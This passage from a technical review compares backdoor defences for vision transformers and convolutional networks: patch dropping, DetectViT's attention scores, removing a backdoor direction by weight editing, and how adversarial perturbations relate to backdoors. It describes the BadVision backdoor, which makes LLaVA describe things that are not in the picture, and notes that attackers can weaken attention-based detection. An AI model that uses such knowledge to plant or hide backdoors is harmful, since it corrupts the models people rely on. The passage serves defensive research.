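For patch triggers, the method detected about as many triggered images in the convolutional networks as in the transformers. The transformers produced fewer false alarms because they tolerate missing patches, not because their backdoors were more visible. A convolutional network trained on images with missing regions might close much of that gap. Doan and colleagues put the false-alarm rate on transformers below 3%, but their own results include a rate of 35% on TinyImageNet. For the whole-image trigger, the method detected far more triggered images in the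 transformers than in the convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, but only slightly more on GTSRB.

Doan's team found that ViT lost more accuracy than convolutional networks when patches of clean images were shuffled, which is hard to reconcile with Naseer and colleagues' finding that transformers lost less. Doan's team used smaller images and a range of square sizes, which may explain the difference, but PatchShuffle's advantage on transformers could then depend on the dataset.

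A defender who has only a poisoned training set can use the same method to clean it. Doan and colleagues trained each network for 50 epochs on the poisoned data, removed every image that the method flagged, and trained again. This reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to roughly chance level in transformers and convolutional networks alike. The method also discarded clean images, which lowered clean accuracy by different amounts in different networks. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.6% in ViT, from 68.7% to 64.8% in ResNet-18 and from 81.0% to 72.3% in BiT.

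### Comparing attention heads

Patch dropping needs many extra runs of the network for every image, and it needs a class label to monitor, which captioning models don't have. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the attention weights that a ViT already computes. On a clean image, different heads attend to different places and spread their attention to a similar degree. A conspicuous trigger patch makes nearly all heads attend to the same spot, while a faint trigger across the whole image affects some heads far more than others.

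To measure the first disturbance, let a_h be the attention that the class token gives to each patch in head h, rescaled to add up to 1. For each layer, Huang and colleagues average the cosine similarity between all pairs of heads, then take the highest value in any layer:

S_cons = max over layers of [mean over pairs h, h′ of cos(a_h, a_h′)]

For the second, they compute each head's entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and zero when it all falls on one patch:

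H_h = −Σ_i a_h,i log a_h,i

S_var = max over layers of [variance of H_h across the heads]

An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches has an entropy of log 196, or about 5.3. One that divides its attention equally among four patches has an entropy of about 1.4. If half the heads in a layer are of each kind, the variance of their entropies is about 3.8. If all the entropies in a layer are within half a unit of each other, the variance is at most about 0.06.

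The defender computes both scores on 64 or 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset, and sets each threshold three standard deviations above the mean. An image that exceeds either threshold counts as triggered. Huang and colleagues tested four attacks designed for ViTs or for models that contain them:

| Model and attack | Trigger | Detected | False alarms | Detected by S_cons alone | Detected by S_var alone |
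|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, BadViT | Patch | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 80.4% |
| DeiT, TrojViT | Several patches | 90.8% | 5.9% | 90.4% | 44.2% |
| CLIP, BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 89.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5's encoder, BadVision | Whole image | 96.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.0% |

LLaVA is a multimodal language model that processes images with a ViT from CLIP. The BadVision attack changes only this encoder, yet it makes the language model describe things that are not in the picture. Because many models share the same few encoders, it is useful to be able to inspect an encoder without the model's text output. Patch dropping could not be applied to LLaVA. On the other three attacks, Huang's team measured detection rates of 87% to 91% for Doan's method, with false-alarm rates of 18% to 27%. Doan's method took about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.02 for DetectViT.

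The false-alarm rates in the table depend on the clean images used to set the thresholds. BadCLIP's rate was 0.2% when the thresholds were set with 128 photographs of plants and animals. With 128 images from each of six other sources, it ranged from 2.7% to 8.5%. In these tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger, so out of 1,000 images sent to LLaVA, the method would catch 48 of the 50 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 28 clean ones. If only one image in 1,000 had a trigger, nearly all the alarms would be false.

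DetectViT is strong evidence that backdoors leave traces in attention, but it has no counterpart for convolutional networks, so it cannot show that transformers are easier to defend. It also needs a class token, which Swin lacks. Attackers who anticipate attention-based detection can make DetectViT less effective.

### A backdoor as one direction

A ViT's shortcut connections add the output of every block to a running vector for each token. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, asked whether a backdoor corresponds to a single direction in that vector. They took ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench with several kinds of backdoor and ran each clean image x through the network together with a copy x_t that had the trigger. At layer l, the backdoor direction is the average difference between the two:

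r = mean over all pairs of (x_t at layer l − x at layer l)

They computed this vector for the class token alone and for all tokens joined together. If the vector represents the trigger, adding it to a clean image's activations should activate the backdoor, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should switch it off. Adding the all-token vector made the model assign 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class, and subtracting it restored the true class for 53.8% of triggered images. The class-token vector was less effective, at 67.6% and 21.3%.

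The researchers then removed the direction from the network permanently. They took r from the layer where its effect increased most sharply, scaled it to length 1, and changed every weight matrix W that writes to the running vector:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

This deletes the part of each output that lies along r and leaves the rest unchanged. If r were (0, 1), for example, an output of (2, 5) would become (2, 0). The edit removes only one of the output's 768 dimensions.

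Averaged over 33 backdoored models, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited networks classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, whose success rate at a 5% poisoning rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, so one direction did not capture the whole backdoor.

Average clean accuracy also hides a drop in recall for one class, evidently the attacker's target. Recall here is the share of that class's images that the network recognises. In the detailed CIFAR-100 results, it fell from 90% to 0% at the 5% poisoning rate in the model with a TrojanNN backdoor, a patch attack. In the WaNet model, it fell from 75% to 14%. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the class makes up only 1% of the test images. In these models, the direction apparently represented the target class as well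 as the trigger.

The edit is not yet a practical defence, as Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge, because computing r requires the trigger, which a defender would first have to reconstruct from the network. They also did not apply the method to convolutional networks. Earlier methods for those networks mostly look for a set of backdoor neurons, which suits transformers less well because a transformer's features need not correspond to individual neurons.

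The direction also let the researchers follow different triggers through the layers. BadNets and TrojanNN place a fixed pattern in one region, and detecting it requires features specific to that position. The all-token vector controlled these backdoors from the earliest layers, but information about the trigger reached the class token late. WaNet, SSBA (which Lee and colleagues call ISSBA) and BPP, which slightly coarsens the colours, make small changes throughout the image. The network can detect these changes in each token separately, and their direction appeared in the class token earlier. The researchers found the same contrast between BadNets and WaNet in DeiT-S and Swin-S, although in Swin-S they had to average all the tokens instead of using a class token. The blended trigger covers the whole image but behaved more like a patch in the early layers. Its picture is fixed, so each position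 contains a different piece of it.

This difference led to a way of detecting backdoors from the weights alone, without any images, in about a minute per model. The method checks whether the early layers produce unusually strong output in the direction that the final layer uses to identify one class. An ordinary network should need more processing before it can favour a class, but a backdoor can bypass that processing. The method detected WaNet and BPP easily and SSBA only sometimes, and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Defences that look for unusual attention tend to work better on patch triggers than on whole-image triggers, although DetectViT's second score also catches a whole-image trigger.

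### Adversarial perturbations and backdoors

If a backdoor is a direction inside the network, an adversarial perturbation might activate it without the trigger. Earlier research on convolutional networks found that adversarial attacks on backdoored models often produce the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on ViTs by running five steps of PGD on clean images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the backdoor direction, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 at a 10% poisoning rate, with similarities measured about halfway through the network.

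| Backdoor | Attacked images that went to the target class | Similarity for those images | Similarity for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 41% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| WaNet | 4% | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BadNets | 8% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With 100 classes, about 1% of images would reach the target class by chance. PGD clearly used the BPP backdoor, and it seems to have used WaNet's in the few images that reached the target. With BadNets, the similarity rose only in the last layers, probably because the network was by then predicting the target class. A perturbation limited to 8/255 can imitate a faint whole-image trigger but cannot draw a conspicuous patch, which would explain the difference. The shares of images that reached the target with BadNets and WaNet are weak evidence by themselves, because PGD sent similar numbers of images to some other classes.

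The researchers also ran 15 steps of PGD on triggered images. About 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class, depending on the attack. In the later layers, the change in the class token pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, even in images that ended up in a different wrong class. PGD apparently has to undo the trigger's effect before it can change the prediction. That would explain an earlier finding that triggered images take more steps to flip than clean ones, a difference some defences use to identify triggered images.

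Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training, which makes networks more robust to adversarial examples, can also make them more vulnerable to backdoors. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, interpreted the result more narrowly. They wrote in their *Meta Review* (2020) that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones, and therefore pick up triggers that always appear with the same class. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, but a strong, consistent trigger is not fragile. One reviewer thought the experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only partly supported the trade-off.

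Later work suggests that the kind of adversarial training matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues varied the type and size of the training perturbations and found that training on spatial distortions made networks notably robust to common patch backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies that found that networks more robust to some adversarial attacks were more vulnerable to backdoors. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, however, the studies linking the two used convolutional networks. Nobody has established whether the trade-off is weaker or stronger in transformers, so a team that trains a ViT adversarially cannot assume that this also makes backdoors less likely.

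### Defences built for convolutional networks

Researchers developed and tested most backdoor defences on convolutional networks, usually ResNets. Karayalçin and colleagues note that these defences perform much worse on ViTs. In the broadest comparison, Abad and colleagues ran representative defences on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, using each defence's default settings.

The clearest case is Trap-and-Replace, a defence that steers the backdoor into a small part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average success rate of five attacks from about 75% to about 7% in DenseNet-121, but only from about 77% to about 51% in ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved clean accuracy in the convolutional networks but reduced it substantially in the ViT. Three methods for detecting backdoored models also worked slightly better, on average, on ResNet-18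 than on the other architectures.

One counterexample comes from ImageNet, where Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the training data before main training, held the attack success rate to about 1% or less in all four architectures. Clean accuracy stayed between roughly 66% and 80%, and the ViT was the most usable of the defended networks. A defence that filters data may transfer well between architectures because it does not depend on how the final network represents a trigger. Most of the other defences failed on ImageNet in every architecture, either leaving the backdoor in place or destroying clean accuracy.

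The default settings may have put the ViT at a disadvantage, since the designers had mostly chosen them for convolutional networks. When Abad's team repeated one experiment ten times with ResNet-18, attack success after the defence varied widely from run to run for more than half the methods, so a difference of a few points between architectures in a single run would mean little. The 44-point gap for Trap-and-Replace is harder to dismiss.

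The way researchers create the backdoor can also bias the comparison towards one family. Zhu and colleagues point out that attacks on transformers commonly start from a clean pre-trained model and add the backdoor by fine-tuning. In their view, this keeps the model's ordinary knowledge separate from the backdoor. Many experiments on convolutional networks instead train on poisoned data from random weights, so the network learns both together. A defence that removes a backdoor cleanly from a fine-tuned ViT may be benefiting from that separation. Researchers would need to run the same test on a fine-tuned convolutional network before crediting the result to attention.
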